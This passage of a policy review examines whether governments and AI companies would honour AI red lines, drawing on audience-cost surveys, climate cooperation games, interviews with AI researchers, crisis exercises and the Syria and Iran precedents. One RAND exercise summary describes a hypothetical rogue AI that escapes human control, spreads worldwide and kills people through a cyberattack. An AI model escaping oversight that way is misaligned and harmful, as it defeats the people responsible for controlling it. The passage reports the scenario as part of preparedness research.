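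Levy and colleagues compare presidents who ended up doing the same thing. In that comparison, a president loses 22 points for making an empty threat and 12 for breaking a promise to stay out. They suggest that the gap may come from the wording, because the threat specified what would trigger it, while many respondents may have taken the promise to apply only "for now". If that is right, a leader would probably lose more points for breaking a promise of restraint that specified exactly what it ruled out and for how long.

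A leader who has already made a promise can only choose whether to keep it. After promising to stay out, the president gets 51 percent approval by keeping his word and 41 percent by breaking it. Losing ten points would matter to most politicians, but it is hard to say whether that would outweigh the gain from racing ahead of a rival. The earlier theory requires an audience cost larger than that gain, and a survey that measures approval can't put the two on the same scale.

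Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, made a similar complaint about Tomz's experiment. It shows that leaders lose support by backing down, but not how this compares with the support they would lose by going to war, so it can't establish whether a threat is believable. Trager and Vavreck's two large survey experiments measured approval after every outcome of a crisis, including war. In an equivalent experiment for AI, people would judge a leader who keeps a red line while a competitor overtakes her. The surveys on military crises can't show whether voters would mind that more than a broken promise.

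### Saying that the threshold was set too early

The last row of the table gives the most reason to doubt that public promises will bind leaders. A president who threatened force and then backed down, citing new information, was 14 points more popular than one who had never made a threat, and 36 points more popular than one who backed down without explanation. When a president broke a promise to stay out, the same explanation raised popularity by ten points and cut the penalty to two points, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

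Levy and colleagues borrowed this part of their design from Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz, who reported in *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision* (2012) that audience costs shrink sharply when a president can point to new information. In their survey, 39 percent approved of a president who backed down with this explanation and 33 percent approved of one who had stayed out from the start. The six-point difference was not statistically significant, so there is stronger evidence that voters forgive such a leader than that they reward her.

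The explanation may not need to be detailed. In *Is There a Trump Effect?*, Evers, Fisher and Schaaf (2019) varied whether the leader who backed down was Donald Trump, Barack Obama or an unnamed president. Trump and Obama could both reduce the penalty by saying that the retreat was in America's interest. Even Democrats who doubted Trump's credibility accepted this explanation from him.

Suppose a chief executive has promised not to release a model above a certain capability threshold without strong safeguards. A new model reaches the threshold, and she announces that the company set it before anyone understood how little such a model would help an attacker. This closely resembles the new-information treatment, and the surveys suggest that she would lose little support. A head of government might even gain support after threatening to halt any project that crossed a red line and then allowing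 one to continue on scientists' advice.

She may also be right. Developers set thresholds for models that don't exist yet, using tests they expect to improve, and a company that could never revise a threshold would have good reason to set it too high. But the public can't tell an honest revision from an excuse.

In one respect, the experiments make the excuse look easier to use than it would be in a real dispute. Respondents were told as fact that the president had new information and that military experts agreed with his change of course. In a real dispute, the explanation comes from someone with an interest in it, and critics can respond. Levy and colleagues tested the new intelligence and the experts' agreement separately in a follow-up, and either one alone reduced the penalty. But no version of their survey included an expert who disagreed.

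A company can write down in advance what evidence would justify raising a threshold, and name an outside body to say publicly whether the evidence meets that standard. It can also agree to revise thresholds only on a fixed schedule, so that it can't raise one whenever a new model would exceed it. These measures don't stop a chief executive from changing her mind, but they give journalists, staff and legislators a way to tell whether the evidence justified the change.

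### Do leaders pay these costs in real crises?

Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard think the surveys measure something that hardly matters in practice. In *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011), they reviewed international crises since 1945 in which a democracy threatened an authoritarian state. They closely studied the ones that should have been easiest for the theory to explain, and still found very little sign of audience costs. In the Suez crisis of 1956, their clearest example of an ultimatum, the threatening side backed down and its public did not punish it.

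Their explanation starts with leaders valuing flexibility, so that they seldom make a threat that leaves no way out. In September 1962, President Kennedy warned that "the gravest issues" would arise if the Soviet Union put offensive missiles in Cuba. When the missiles turned up, his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, pointed out that the warning hadn't committed them to any particular response: "We said we'd act. Well, how will we act?" Surveillance or a blockade would have kept the promise as well as an invasion would. Kennedy said he wished he had said he didn't care about the missiles.

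Snyder and Borghard also argue that the public cares more about the policy than about consistency. They found no case in which a public that opposed using force punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. Where leaders did fear punishment, the public had usually wanted a hard line before the threat, and had often pushed the leader into making it. Americans were already hostile to Castro's Cuba when Kennedy gave his warning, so accepting the missiles would have angered the public even without it.

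Defenders of the theory reply that punishment is rare because leaders who fear it avoid risky threats. Snyder and Borghard accept part of this, but they point out that leaders do sometimes get caught bluffing, and that we can then look at what happens to them.

They suspect that surveys inflate the penalty by drawing respondents' attention directly to the broken threat, which news coverage may not do. Later work by the political scientist Joshua Kertzer and several co-authors partly supports them. Kertzer's team repeated well-known survey experiments with varying amounts of detail. Presenting a scenario as hypothetical made no substantive difference, but adding context weakened the effects, and real politics has far more context than any survey.

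The critique probably applies more strongly to AI, since most voters will never hear that a model has crossed a capability threshold. The escape routes that Snyder and Borghard list also have counterparts in AI. A leader can say that her model is not the kind the red line covered, or that a minor new safeguard is the strong response she promised. And if punishment depends on what the public already wants, getting a chief executive to sign a pledge is the easier part of a campaign. The campaign also needs people who want the limit for its own sake and would be angry about the crossing even without the pledge.

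A public promise is also meant to convince rivals. Snyder and Borghard doubt that it does this well either, since authoritarian governments often misread politics in democracies. In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) tested how such signals are received by 89 current and former members of Israel's parliament, the Knesset, and by ordinary Israelis. They compared public threats, which tie a leader's hands, with expensive preparations, whose cost is sunk. Both groups saw a leader who did either as more resolved. But the politicians differed a good deal in how much they believed the signals, depending on their general outlook on foreign policy rather than their military or political experience. The study measured how firm a leader looked, not how much support she would lose. It also concerned resolve to fight, and a promise to hold back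 may be harder to believe because rivals can't observe restraint the way they can observe troop movements.

### Games with a shared disaster

A second line of experiments puts several people in the position of rivals who will all suffer if they don't restrain themselves enough. Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced the best-known version in *The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma and the Prevention of Simulated Dangerous Climate Change* (2008). Six students each start with €40. In each of ten rounds, every student pays €0, €2 or €4 into a shared account without knowing what the others will pay, and then sees what they paid. If the account holds at least €120 at the end, everyone keeps what they have left. If it holds less, the students lose all their remaining money with a probability they have known from the start.

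A fair share is €2 a round, which leaves each student with €20. Milinski and colleagues ran ten groups at each of three probabilities.

| Chance of losing everything if the group falls short | Each student keeps, if all pay a fair share | Each student can expect, if nobody pays | Groups that reached €120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

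The students in the bottom row acted sensibly, since paying made them worse off on average. The top row is more troubling because half of the groups failed even though paying a fair share was five times as good as a group-wide refusal and everyone knew exactly how much the group needed. Most of the failed groups fell just short, which suggests that students held back early on in the hope that others would make up the difference.

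Talking helps somewhat. In *Inequality, Communication, and the Avoidance of Disastrous Climate Change in a Public Goods Game* (2011), Alessandro Tavoni and colleagues let players announce how much they intended to pay. More groups avoided disaster when players could make these non-binding announcements, including groups in which some players had started out richer than others.

In all of these games, the players know where the disaster begins. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested what happens when players don't know this in *Climate Negotiations Under Scientific Uncertainty* (2012), an experiment with 400 students in groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to 20 chips, ten costing 10 cents each and ten costing €1 each. Every chip contributed paid each member of the group 5 cents. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15. Before contributing, the students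 proposed a group target and pledged individual amounts, but neither was binding.

The students are playing an assurance game, in which each should give 15 chips only if the others do. Suppose that nine students give 15 chips each, for a total of 135. The tenth student's ten cheap chips alone would leave the group short, but adding five expensive ones would cost her €5 and save her €15, so she should add them. If the others give only their cheap chips, she can't close the gap alone and should keep her money.

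If the threshold is instead equally likely to be any number from 100 to 200 chips, each chip the group gives beyond 100 lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. To the student who pays for it, that is worth 1 percent of €15, or 15 cents. She also gets the 5 cents that every chip returns, so she spends €1 to gain 20 cents. The group as a whole gains ten times as much, €2. Everyone would be better off if everyone gave more, but each student loses money on every extra chip she gives, so uncertainty about the threshold has turned the assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma.

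The students behaved much as this arithmetic predicts. Most groups that knew the threshold avoided disaster, and they did about as well when the size of the loss was uncertain, anywhere between €10 and €20. When the threshold was uncertain, cooperation collapsed and disaster was almost inevitable. Students in these groups still proposed ambitious targets, but they pledged less than the targets required and contributed less than they had pledged.

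In a follow-up, *Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty About Climate Tipping Points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg varied the width of the range in which the threshold could lie. Behaviour changed abruptly at a certain width. Groups almost always crossed the threshold when the range was wider than this, and often stopped short of it when the range was narrower. The payoffs of the 2012 game show why. If the range is R chips wide, an extra chip is worth €15/R plus 5 cents to the person giving it, which covers its cost of €1 only when R is less than about 16. Cutting the range from 100 chips to 50 would therefore not change behaviour, even though it would be a great scientific achievement.

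Players can also tolerate a wider range when they stand to lose more. If the loss were €95 instead of €15, an extra chip would be worth its price even with a range of 100. A leader who believes she personally faces ruin might hold back despite very uncertain science, while one who expects a damaging but survivable accident would need the science to be much more certain.

AI thresholds are more uncertain than those Barrett and Dannenberg studied, because nobody can put agreed odds on where the danger starts. Dannenberg and other colleagues tested the effect of unknown odds in *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds* (2015). Every group succeeded when it knew the threshold. Groups did worse when they knew only the odds, and worst when they did not know the odds either. Early and credible commitments by some members helped groups cope.

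### Vague lines and uncertain dangers

The experiments varied how much players knew about the danger. They did not test how clearly a rule was worded, so they do not show that red lines should be precise. Negotiators can write an exact limit on what a model may do while scientists still disagree widely about when models become dangerous. The students with an uncertain threshold were in roughly this position. They could choose an exact target for themselves, but many of them then ignored it because nothing in particular happened at that number.

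A precise red line could work better if crossing it had a consequence. If each student had lost €15 when the group missed an agreed target of 150 chips, regardless of where the real threshold was, the students would in effect have been playing the version of the game that most groups won. The equivalent for AI is an automatic penalty for crossing the agreed limit, such as losing access to allied markets, whether or not the model turns out to be harmful. The penalty would deter crossing the limit as a known danger would. The limit must be worded precisely, because nobody can attach an automatic penalty to a phrase like "unacceptable risk".

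The other route is better research on dangerous capabilities. Because of the dividing line, years of this research might narrow the experts' disagreement without changing any leader's behaviour, and then a little more research might change it a lot. A funder who judged the research by its early effect on policy could easily give up too soon.

The games probably understate how hard it is to cooperate on AI in one respect. Contributions in the games add up, so a generous student can make up for a selfish one, whereas a single developer can usually cross a limit on dangerous models even if all the others hold back. On the other hand, the heads of government and chief executives involved number fewer than ten, know who the others are, and can negotiate for months, while the students had anonymous partners and one short session.

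### Giving officials the evidence

*How Research Affects Policy* (2021), by Jonas Hjort and colleagues, is the largest test of whether officials act on the evidence they receive. It involved officials from 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In one experiment, mayors were willing to pay to learn the results of policy evaluations, and they changed their beliefs when they saw them. They valued studies with larger samples more, which suggests that they were paying attention to quality, but they didn't care whether a study came from a rich country or a poor one.

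In the other experiment, Hjort and colleagues told a random set of mayors about research showing that reminder letters are a cheap way to get more taxpayers to pay on time. Those mayors' municipalities were later 10 percentage points more likely to be sending such letters, a large effect for a short briefing. But a mayor who sends reminder letters gets more revenue at almost no cost, can order them herself, and upsets few people who matter to her. A red line is expensive, powerful people will oppose it, and nobody will see the accidents it prevents.

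Work with legislators gives more modest grounds for hope. *Lawmakers' Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved* (2021), by Max Crowley, Taylor Scott and colleagues, reports a randomised trial in the US Congress that connected some offices with researchers on child and family policy. Those offices came to value research more for understanding issues, and the bills they introduced used it more. However, many introduced bills never pass, and child and family policy, unlike AI policy, does not involve competition with rival states.

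At least one field experiment has dealt with AI. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023), Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff emailed more than 7,300 American state legislators about AI policy, in partnership with The Future Society, which later helped to organise the Global Call. Some emails told a story about a person whom AI had affected, others gave expert information, and a third set did neither. The researchers tracked who clicked on links or signed up for a webinar. Stories and expert information both attracted more interest than the plain emails, and stories did at least as well as expert information. The result is useful to someone trying to get a meeting, but it reveals little about what a legislator would do afterwards, because clicking a link takes almost no effort.

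The strength of evidence may not decide whether officials act on it. Stefano DellaVigna, Woojin Kim and Elizabeth Linos (2024), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, followed 30 American cities that had run 73 randomised trials of changes to their own letters and messages. City officials had asked for the evidence and helped to produce it, yet the cities adopted the tested changes in only 27 percent of cases. The strength of the results did little to predict adoption. The most important factor was whether the trial had altered a letter the city was already sending, because the change then stayed in place without anyone setting up something new.

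This is a reason to build the test for a red line into a process that will run anyway. If a company already holds a review before each release, the capability results can go on its agenda with a rule attached. A separate warning to a minister who has no routine for handling it is more like a new letter, which an official would have to decide to start sending.

### From voters, students and mayors to leaders

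Kertzer's *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022) found that political scientists exaggerate the difference between political elites and ordinary people, which weakens the objection that results from students don't apply to presidents. The paper pools 162 pairs of results from experiments run on both groups. Where elites do hold different attitudes, the reason is often their education, age, sex and similar characteristics rather than any special expertise.

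Politicians are likely to make the same mistakes that people make in laboratories. Experiments in Belgium, Canada and Israel found that serving politicians were more inclined than other people to keep investing in something because they had already paid for it, and to stick with whichever option was presented as the status quo. The first habit is a problem for a limit that takes effect only when an expensive model is finished. The second is a reason to use automatic triggers, because they make the pause the status quo.

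A leader's colleagues may not correct her either. In three large experiments on group decisions about foreign policy, Kertzer and other co-authors found that groups were as prone as individuals to biases that favour confrontation, with or without a leader in charge. The group's membership does seem to matter, however. Another of his studies, a historical one, examined 2,685 discussions between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. Presidents were more likely to choose confrontation when hawks dominated the discussion, even after allowing for the president's own views. The choice of people who discuss AI risk with a president may therefore matter more than a briefing on it.

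Elected leaders do at least consider voters' views. Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo (2019), in *Public Opinion and Decisions About Military Force in Democracies*, gave members of the Knesset a hypothetical crisis and varied what the members were told about public opinion. They were more willing to use force when the public favoured it, and they expected serious political consequences for going against the public. This fits Snyder and Borghard's view that what people want done matters more than what a leader has said. It also means that a president's behaviour on a red line should depend a good deal on whether voters support the limit when enforcing it requires real sacrifices.

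The results are hardest to apply to the head of an AI company. Nobody votes for her, but she can be punished by directors, investors, large customers and researchers she can't easily replace. These people know far more than survey respondents about whether a threshold was set too early, so the new-information excuse should work less well on them. But many of them own shares that will be worth more if the model is released, and an experiment on voters judging a distant war can't show whether knowledge or financial interest will influence these people more.

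## Interviews and crisis exercises with AI researchers and officials

AI researchers can judge better than most people whether a company has set a threshold too early, and some have told interviewers what they think of red lines. Officials have also played ministers and presidential advisers in simulated AI crises. This evidence is about AI itself, unlike the climate games and the surveys about wars. But it comes from small groups of volunteers who risked nothing by their answers or moves.

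### A red line for AI that builds better AI

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers about the danger of AI systems doing AI research and so speeding up the creation of their own successors. Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 people and held the interviews in August and September 2025. They found 15 of the 25 by searching papers and conference workshops on the subject, and the other ten through personal contacts or other interviewees' recommendations. Eleven worked or had worked at frontier AI companies, and nine were academics.

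Twenty of the 25 researchers ranked automated AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks, but the group was split on whether a red line was a good response. According to Field and colleagues, almost all favoured transparency, which could mean requiring companies to report how much of their research they have automated. But a researcher can want both transparency and a red line, and only five clearly preferred transparency to fixed thresholds.

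The interviewees had good reason to want more transparency. Of the 20 who gave a clear view on what companies would do with models that can do AI research, ten expected companies to keep them for internal use and only four expected a public release. The most common explanation was that a release would help competitors. If the ten are right, a company could cross this red line without anyone outside knowing. One frontier-company researcher predicted that the government would intervene and "the FBI would raid them", but the government could do that only if it knew the line had been crossed.

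Chief executives, on the other hand, probably understand the danger already. The interviewees at frontier companies all said that people at their companies regularly discussed AI improving itself, and one was impressed by how openly the company's leaders raised their worries.

The split may not apply to other red lines. Field and colleagues asked only about automated research, where a line is unusually hard to define. Someone who rejects that line could still support a ban on models that help build biological weapons. None of the interviewees ran a frontier company, and the 157 people who didn't take part may think differently.

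### Precise thresholds and the dangers they stand for

The interviewees' first objection was that a red line can hardly be both precise and meaningful. A harmless model might reach a benchmark score that a dangerous one misses. As one forecaster put it, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger. But an abstract threshold such as "autonomous self-improvement" is very hard to measure. Developers already use AI to write code for new models, so a ban would have to specify how much AI help to allow.

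OpenAI's 2025 safety framework shows how hard it is to choose a red line that gives enough warning and can be measured. The company promised to halt development if either of two things happened, and to keep it halted until it had specified strong enough safeguards. One was the development of a superhuman AI research scientist, which might give enough warning but is hard to test for. The other was a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. That is easier to measure, but by then AI would already have been speeding up research for months.

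Thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks have a similar problem. Drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the field has no agreed best method for estimating these risks. Nuclear engineers can list the ways a reactor might fail and estimate how likely each one is, but nobody can make such a list for a general-purpose model that people use in many settings. Two experts could therefore accept the same test result and still disagree widely about how much harm to expect.

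One reply is that a crude rule has advantages. A former frontier-company researcher called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", and a chief executive will find it harder to dispute a number than a judgement. Campaigners also suggest putting the prohibition in a law or treaty and letting experts update the technical definition as the science improves. This answers much of the objection if the companies whose models are about to cross the line don't control the updates.

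The interviewees also doubted that anyone could enforce a red line. One said it would be "a nightmare" to get people to verify that they were following the rules, and some thought enforcement would require authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance. Whether they are right depends on what monitoring can detect and how much it would intrude on privacy, and interviews can't settle those questions.

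### Too early or too late

Another objection is that a red line could come too early and block useful work, or come too late to be useful. One researcher at a frontier company thought AI might reach any threshold set now and turn out to be "not that big of a deal", making the threshold look silly in hindsight.

The organisers of the Global Call concede part of this. OpenAI was nervous about releasing GPT-2, its 2019 language model. The organisers now think that banning models at the level of its successor, GPT-3, would probably have been a mistake, though they say caution was reasonable given what people knew then. But they argue that there may be no obvious moment to act, because they expect neither a sudden jump between today's models and superintelligence nor a big warning accident. People could therefore pass the point of no return without realising it, and a red line is useful only if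 it comes before that point.

This is a good argument for drawing a line early, but it doesn't help anyone decide where. In 2019, it could have supported a ban on GPT-3. The choice depends on how bad each mistake would be. Suppose C is the loss from delayed benefits if development halts before the next model, L is the loss from passing the point of no return, and p is the chance that the next model passes it. Halting is worthwhile if p × L is greater than C, or p > C/L. If L is a thousand times C, a chance of just over one in a thousand is enough. Someone who thinks the loss would be that large will want to halt at almost every new model, which is what the sceptics fear.

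The solution is to make the early response less drastic. A first threshold could require only reports and outside testing, with a halt reserved for a later one. This would avoid most of the harm that worried the frontier-company researcher, who objected to early thresholds because he feared bans. It would also give interviewees who preferred mandatory reporting much of what they wanted. But reporting meets only the first of the four conditions for a leader to act, which is that the leader is informed. Someone still has to decide to halt, and crisis exercises give some idea of how officials would approach that decision.

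### Officials in a simulated crisis

RAND, a non-profit American research institute, runs two-hour exercises in which ten to sixteen people typically play the president's senior national security advisers. They hear about an AI crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future and debate what to recommend, then debate again after the situation changes, usually for the worse. RAND's Girven counted 52 sessions using nine scenarios in the year to October 2025, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the total in the hundreds.

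A European version comes closest to a decision about a red line. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes three sessions, in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals are using a model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks, and the players' own government has funded its developer. Acting against the developer would mean admitting a failure and damaging a national asset. Halfway through, a competitor releases an equally capable model with few safeguards, which anyone can download and run, so the government loses most of its leverage.

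Nobody had agreed beforehand what would count as a national crisis, so the officials spent time debating whether they faced one. They couldn't assess the model independently and had to rely on whatever its developer chose to tell them. Afterwards, they wanted thresholds agreed in advance, their own technical experts, and regular information from developers, which governments could demand in return for public money.

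A leader would need much the same things to honour a red line. The exercises show that officials want them in a crisis, but not that officials would act if they had them. RAND could test this by running the same scenario with and without an agreed threshold and randomly assigning players to the two versions.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six sessions of an earlier American exercise. The scenario began with reports that China was spending $200 billion to achieve, within a year, artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at any intellectual task. A leading American company then claimed to have reached AGI and asked for government support. Players often recommended investment and looser energy rules, and some suggested giving companies access to classified data. Those most worried about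 falling behind China wanted to speed up American work or slow down China's, while those most worried about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead to reach an understanding with Beijing.

The players reacted to the same news in opposite ways, depending on which danger they thought was greater. A threshold agreed in advance might have narrowed that disagreement. But this scenario is a poor test of willingness to stop, because the company was asking for help, which made support the natural thing to discuss.

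In another scenario, AI agents have already escaped human control. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues ran it four times with 50 players, 17 of them current or former officials and the rest analysts (*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, 2025). The players first learned that a cyberattack by an unknown attacker had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. If China was responsible, they wanted an assertive response, but if a rogue AI was, they would need China's help to contain it.

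A week later in the game, the players learned that it was a rogue AI and had spread around the world. They wanted to shut down the infected systems but didn't know which ones to choose or whether the government could do it. They discussed options ranging from isolating a data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. They said the United States had no plan for this, and they wanted a back channel to Beijing that was already in place. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by that stage, which supports the campaigners' view that a red line has to come early.

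Even a catastrophe may not make limits on AI the obvious response. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants, who faced a pandemic caused by the accidental release of an AI-generated virus while governments and other groups raced to acquire similar weapons. Participants debated whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them, and their top priority was better monitoring for disease outbreaks.

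### Games in which players race each other

RAND's players advise one government, so no rival player gains if they hold back. In *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game about competition over advanced AI, teams play rival governments and companies, usually American and Chinese. Each turn, a team chooses two policy actions and divides up its research effort, and it can keep either choice secret. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) reviews 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, most with 8 to 12 players.

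In almost all of the games, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to launch the most advanced AI a chance to delay because of safety concerns. No team took it, even though at least 39 of the games included people who worked, or were training to work, on AI or its governance. Teams playing companies spent much of the game telling the others how important safety was, then cut corners near the end.

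Agreements to slow down or develop AI jointly were rare and often broke down. When teams reached one, the facilitator secretly asked each team whether it would comply or cheat. Cheating was harder if the teams had put more work into verification, but usually at least one team with a strong research programme cheated. Teams seldom made audits a priority, although Gruetzemacher and colleagues think the best outcomes came from building trust early and then agreeing to treaties with rigorous verification.

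Some of these results follow from the game's rules. Teams pursue victory conditions and the game has a last turn, so theory predicts racing regardless of who plays. The three facilitators also helped design the game, decided how the players' moves turned out, and co-wrote the paper. They relied partly on memory, since they had filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. Most of the players were Europeans or Americans, so the finding that China's government tended to take safety seriously reflects how Westerners imagine that government.

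The games give reason to doubt that a leader who understands the danger will stop. They can't show how often a real chief executive would stop, because a player who launches an unsafe model loses only a game. Real danger might make a chief executive more careful, but she would also risk her company and fortune by stopping.

Executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies have also been privately rehearsing for a public and political revolt after an AI catastrophe, according to an Axios report quoted in Slashdot's *AI Execs Game Out 'Political Revolt' after a Catastrophic AI Event* (2026). Lawson complains in *The Day After 2* (2026) that people in cyber policy have been treating imagined disasters as evidence of real ones for thirty years. That warning applies to any crisis exercise, and Girven describes the purpose of RAND's as preparedness rather than prediction. The company exercises,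 as reported, begin after the catastrophe. An exercise would be more useful for red lines if it began with a finished model and a worrying test result, and the chief executive had to decide whether to release the model.

### What legislators have signed

Exercises can't show how many politicians would support stopping an AI project either, but signatures give a rough idea of political interest. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* evaluates the work of the campaign group ControlAI, which has been briefing British parliamentarians since December 2024. It cites ControlAI's report that by May 2026, 125 parliamentarians from several parties had signed a statement calling for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems.

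That is a respectable number for a campaign that began with cold calls on a subject few politicians knew well. But the signatories chose to sign after a campaigner asked them to, as did the AI company employees who signed a statement in July 2026, so neither group is representative of its colleagues. Supporting regulation in general is also much less politically risky than supporting a halt to a particular project. It would be more informative to ask a random sample of legislators which test results would justify a halt, and whether they would still support it if it eliminated jobs in their constituency or let a foreign competitor take the lead.

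## How heads of government kept or broke earlier international limits

Politicians risk little when they sign a statement or play a minister in an exercise, but heads of government have had to make real decisions about whether to uphold other limits. Five cases are useful to compare: the American red line on Syrian chemical weapons, the nuclear deal with Iran, the European Union's cap on budget deficits, the ban on biological weapons, and the Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The cases differ in who judged whether someone had crossed the line, what was supposed to happen next, and how many of the four conditions the leaders had: knowledge of the crossing, trust that rivals faced the same limit, authority and a plan, and consequences for doing nothing.

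### Syria's chemical weapons

In August 2012, President Obama said that "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized" in Syria's civil war would be a red line for the United States. He said this would change his "calculus" but did not explain how. *The Obama Doctrine* (Goldberg, 2016) reports that the statement surprised Obama's defence secretary, and that Vice President Biden had repeatedly warned against drawing such a line because he feared they might have to enforce it.

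Obama's red line on chemical weapons in Syria was hard to apply to small or disputed attacks. In March 2013, the Syrian government and the rebels accused each other of a chemical attack that killed more than two dozen people in Aleppo. The White House did not acknowledge until June that the Syrian government had used chemical weapons, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why Obama switched direction on Syria* (2013). By August, the Carnegie Endowment (2013) complained that Obama had wavered over his red line again and damaged his credibility.

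On 21 August 2013, sarin gas killed more than 1,400 people in Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus, according to Goldberg. Obama and his intelligence agencies decided whether this crossed his line, because nobody outside the American government had that job. His director of national intelligence told him the evidence was robust but no "slam dunk". Five American destroyers were ready to fire missiles, and France was preparing to join in.

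Then the British Parliament voted against taking part. *Obama Set for Limited Strike on Syria as British Vote No* (Landler, Shanker and Sanger, 2013) reported that officials said Obama would go ahead anyway. The next day, he told his astonished aides that he would ask Congress first.

Obama later gave Goldberg four reasons for not striking. UN inspectors were still in Syria, the British prime minister had failed to get his parliament's consent, and Obama had long believed that a president's power to use force should have limits. The most important, he said, was that missiles could not eliminate the chemical weapons. Hitting the depots would have released poison, so the targets were the military units that had used the gas. Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, could have survived the strike and boasted of defying the United States.

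Obama therefore had strong evidence and, he insisted, the legal authority to act, but he had no response that would solve the problem. Like Kennedy before the Cuban missile crisis, he had drawn a line without deciding what enforcing it would involve.

Congress never voted on the strike. In his televised *Address to the Nation on the Situation in Syria* on 10 September, Obama (2013) asked congressional leaders to postpone the vote because Russia had offered to help get Assad to give up his chemical weapons. Four days later, the United States and Russia agreed that Syria would eliminate all its chemical weapons material and equipment by mid-2014, according to Ballotpedia's *The Obama administration on Syria, 2009-2017*. The last of Syria's declared chemicals left the country in June 2014.

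The removal did more about the weapons than the planned strike could have. Responsible Statecraft (2023), which opposed the strike, credits the legislators who refused to support it and the diplomacy that followed. Obama gave part of the credit to the threat of force. Both may be right, since the threat could have led Russia to negotiate and the legislators' refusal could have kept Obama negotiating, but we cannot know what Russia would have offered if the destroyers had not been deployed.

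The agreement also depended on Syria declaring all its chemical weapons. After a later chemical attack, Trump blamed Obama, saying he had set a red line and then done "nothing". This was unfair, because the declared stocks had been removed, but the attack shows that removing them had not ended the use of gas.

Goldberg describes angry reactions to the inaction from French, Saudi, Emirati and Jordanian leaders. American voters, who had shown little enthusiasm for a strike, did not punish the president for it. This fits Snyder and Borghard's finding that a public opposed to using force doesn't punish a leader for an empty threat.

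### The Iran deal's snapback

Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and the UN lifted its sanctions. The other parties were Germany and the five permanent members of the Security Council: the United States, Britain, France, Russia and China. If Iran cheated, Russia or China could be expected to veto new sanctions. The negotiators therefore built in a "snapback", which Just Security describes as a veto-proof way to restore the old ones. It works as follows, according to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025):

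1. A party to the deal accuses Iran of "significant non-performance". A joint commission has up to 35 days to resolve the dispute.
2. If the commission fails, the accuser may notify the Security Council. This starts a 30-day clock.
3. If no Council member proposes a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted within ten days, the Council's president must propose one.
4. The resolution passes only if at least nine of the 15 members vote for it and no permanent member vetoes it.
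5. If it hasn't passed by the end of the 30 days, the old sanctions return without another vote.

Here the Council votes on a resolution to keep sanctions lifted, so a single veto restores them, whereas a veto would normally block them. Russia therefore could not use its veto to prevent the sanctions. Once Britain and France wanted them back, the resolution was bound to fail, because either country could veto it (Al-Monitor, 2025).

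A country had to start the procedure before it would run automatically. The United States abandoned the deal in 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions, and Iran responded by exceeding the limits step by step. It eventually enriched uranium to 60 percent purity. The deal allowed 3.67 percent, and weapons need about 90 percent. Britain, France and Germany opened the dispute procedure in January 2020, then suspended it. The United States tried to trigger the snapback that August, but most Council members held that a country that had left the deal could no longer use the snapback.

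The three European governments finally notified the Council on 28 August 2025, probably more because time was running out than because of Iran's breaches. The snapback would expire on 18 October, and Russia was due to take over the Council's presidency at the beginning of that month, so waiting any longer would have meant losing the power for good. By August, Iran had more than 40 times the permitted amount of enriched uranium, and it had shut out the UN's nuclear inspectors after Israeli and American air strikes in June. But the Europeans had known about serious breaches for years.

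They were still willing to postpone the sanctions if Iran let inspectors return, accounted for its uranium and resumed talks with the United States, but Iran did not meet these terms in time. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief* records that the resolution to keep the sanctions lifted got four votes on 19 September, with nine against and two abstentions, so it failed without a veto. A week later, a Russian and Chinese attempt to delay the sanctions for six more months failed by the same margin, according to Global Issues' *UN Security Council blocks China-Russia resolution on Iran sanctions* (2025), and the sanctions returned on schedule.

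The restored UN sanctions on Iran have been hard to enforce because Russia and China refuse to recognise the snapback. The legal case against it, set out in a document circulated at the United Nations (2025), is that the United States and the Europeans had not kept their own side of the deal and that Iran's accusers had not exhausted the dispute procedure. Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) describes how Russia and China then blocked the committee that oversees the sanctions, including by rejecting candidates for its panel of experts. The committee still had no chair and no experts in September 2026, according to The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026).

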